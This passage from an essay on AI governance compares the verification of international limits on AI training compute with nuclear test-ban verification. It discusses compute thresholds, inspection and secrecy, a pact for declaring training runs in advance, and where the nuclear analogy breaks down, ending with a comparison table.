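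The restrictions would also need checking. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, so inspectors could interview many of them and investigate unexplained absences. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might keep inspectors out of classified programs. If AI systems learn to do the research, monitoring human experts will be much less effective.

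MIRI admits that its thresholds rest on two risky assumptions. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. The second is that secret research will not make 10²² FLOP enough afterwards. Barnett adds that there may be no clear sign before either assumption fails. A seismologist can estimate what yield a network with a magnitude-4.0 detection threshold will miss, but there is no comparable formula for estimating the danger of a hidden training run from its compute.

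*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the European Union's threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This is easier than setting the limit for a ban, because a reporting threshold can be raised as the largest training runs grow, while the limit for a ban has to be lowered as dangerous models come to need less compute to train.

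### A pact for warning

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) compares these choices with the gap between three and seven inspections in 1963. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, he concludes that "adequate" verification of AI would also be a political settlement about how much uncertainty to accept.

He expects demands for certainty to make that settlement harder. To check a data center, inspectors may need to know how many chips it has, how they are connected and when they are busy. The same information could reveal how a company trains its models or how fast a country could mobilize its computing power. A government that fears spying will offer less access. Opponents of the agreement can use the added uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which further increase the fear of spying.

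Better monitoring technology may not break this cycle, because AI systems that find violations can also extract secrets from records that look harmless. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a country complied and lets that country check what the equipment collected. He says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined government.

Rivals sometimes allow intrusive inspections when an agreement matters enough to them, as Soviet leaders did when they accepted American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory. The cycle Daley describes can therefore be overcome, but his argument is still a good reason not to demand more access than an agreement needs. Finding every 16-chip cluster would require searching ordinary offices and laboratories, which would expose many secrets unrelated to dangerous AI.

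He considers a less demanding pact, meant to prevent surprise, in which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance but may go on developing AI. They could set the reporting threshold at a size where detection is fairly reliable, much as the Chiefs wanted to do with nuclear tests, and smaller runs would be legal. A missed small run would do little damage to the pact, since neither country would have given up such runs to join.

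The pact would also achieve less, because it would not slow AI development. It therefore offers little to people who expect the next few large runs to be the dangerous ones. Daley concedes that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to warn its rival, and that the monitored indicator would have to change as methods improve. He writes that an alert "provides information, not a warning" if it comes after someone has finished and copied the model, so it must arrive during training.

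### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an early and detailed comparison, reviews agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, American–Soviet limits on arsenals, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used monitoring system had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems failed, most seriously in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb in the 1980s and early 1990s and did some of the work in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. After inspectors discovered the program in 1991, governments gave them more power to look for undeclared sites.

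Baker drew "qualified optimism" from this record. He thought AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if engineers developed ways to check chips without exposing secrets and governments started with a limited system they could strengthen later. He also recommended changing thresholds as algorithms improve.

The record probably looks somewhat better than it was, because undiscovered violations would not appear in it. Baker also limited his argument to training that uses very large numbers of specialized chips, so it supports the view that inspectors could police the largest runs but offers little evidence about small ones. Iraq is also a reason for caution, because the system improved only after a near miss, and an AI agreement might not get a second chance.

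Other writers disagree about how similar the two cases are. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that both technologies need scarce physical inputs that few countries control, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. But the same AI system can help design a medicine or a poison, whereas a country can run nuclear power plants without the equipment most useful for bombs. An AI model is also much easier to pass on than a weapon.

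*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that nuclear monitors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while no accepted method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. This does not rule out a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure power. But compute measures the effort that went into a model and leaves its danger uncertain.

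The comparison helps more with deciding how to judge an agreement than with predicting whether one will succeed. Daley calls it "methodological, not strategic", because some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could win, and countries racing for a decisive lead in AI may not accept that. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, the speaker also uses past treaties to show that governments have done similar things before, but warns against concluding that the proposed agreement would be routine.

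| Question | Small nuclear tests | Small AI training runs | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are small violations easier to hide? | Yes, the signal shrinks with the yield | Yes, small runs need fewer chips and less power | Yes |
| Does the unit keep its meaning? | A kiloton is always the same | A FLOP buys more capability each year | No |
| What does the cheater get? | Measurements for a future weapon | A working model, and sometimes research results | Only for research |
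| How quickly can the gain spread? | Building weapons takes years | Copying a model is quick, but running many copies takes chips | Mostly no |
| Can small experiments replace large ones? | They establish principles but rarely finish strategic weapons | Often not, unless new methods make large runs unnecessary | Partly |
| How much can one miss matter? | Usually a small shift in the balance | Probably little with 2025 methods, possibly a catastrophe later | Less each year |
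| What deters cheating? | The chance of exposure and the cost that follows | The same, but racing again may be too dangerous to threaten | Partly |
| Is there time to respond? | Often years | Weeks or months | No |
| Does inspection expose secrets? | Yes, military ones | Yes, military and commercial ones | Yes |
| Who decides what is adequate? | Governments, within technical limits | Governments, with weaker evidence about the danger | Yes |
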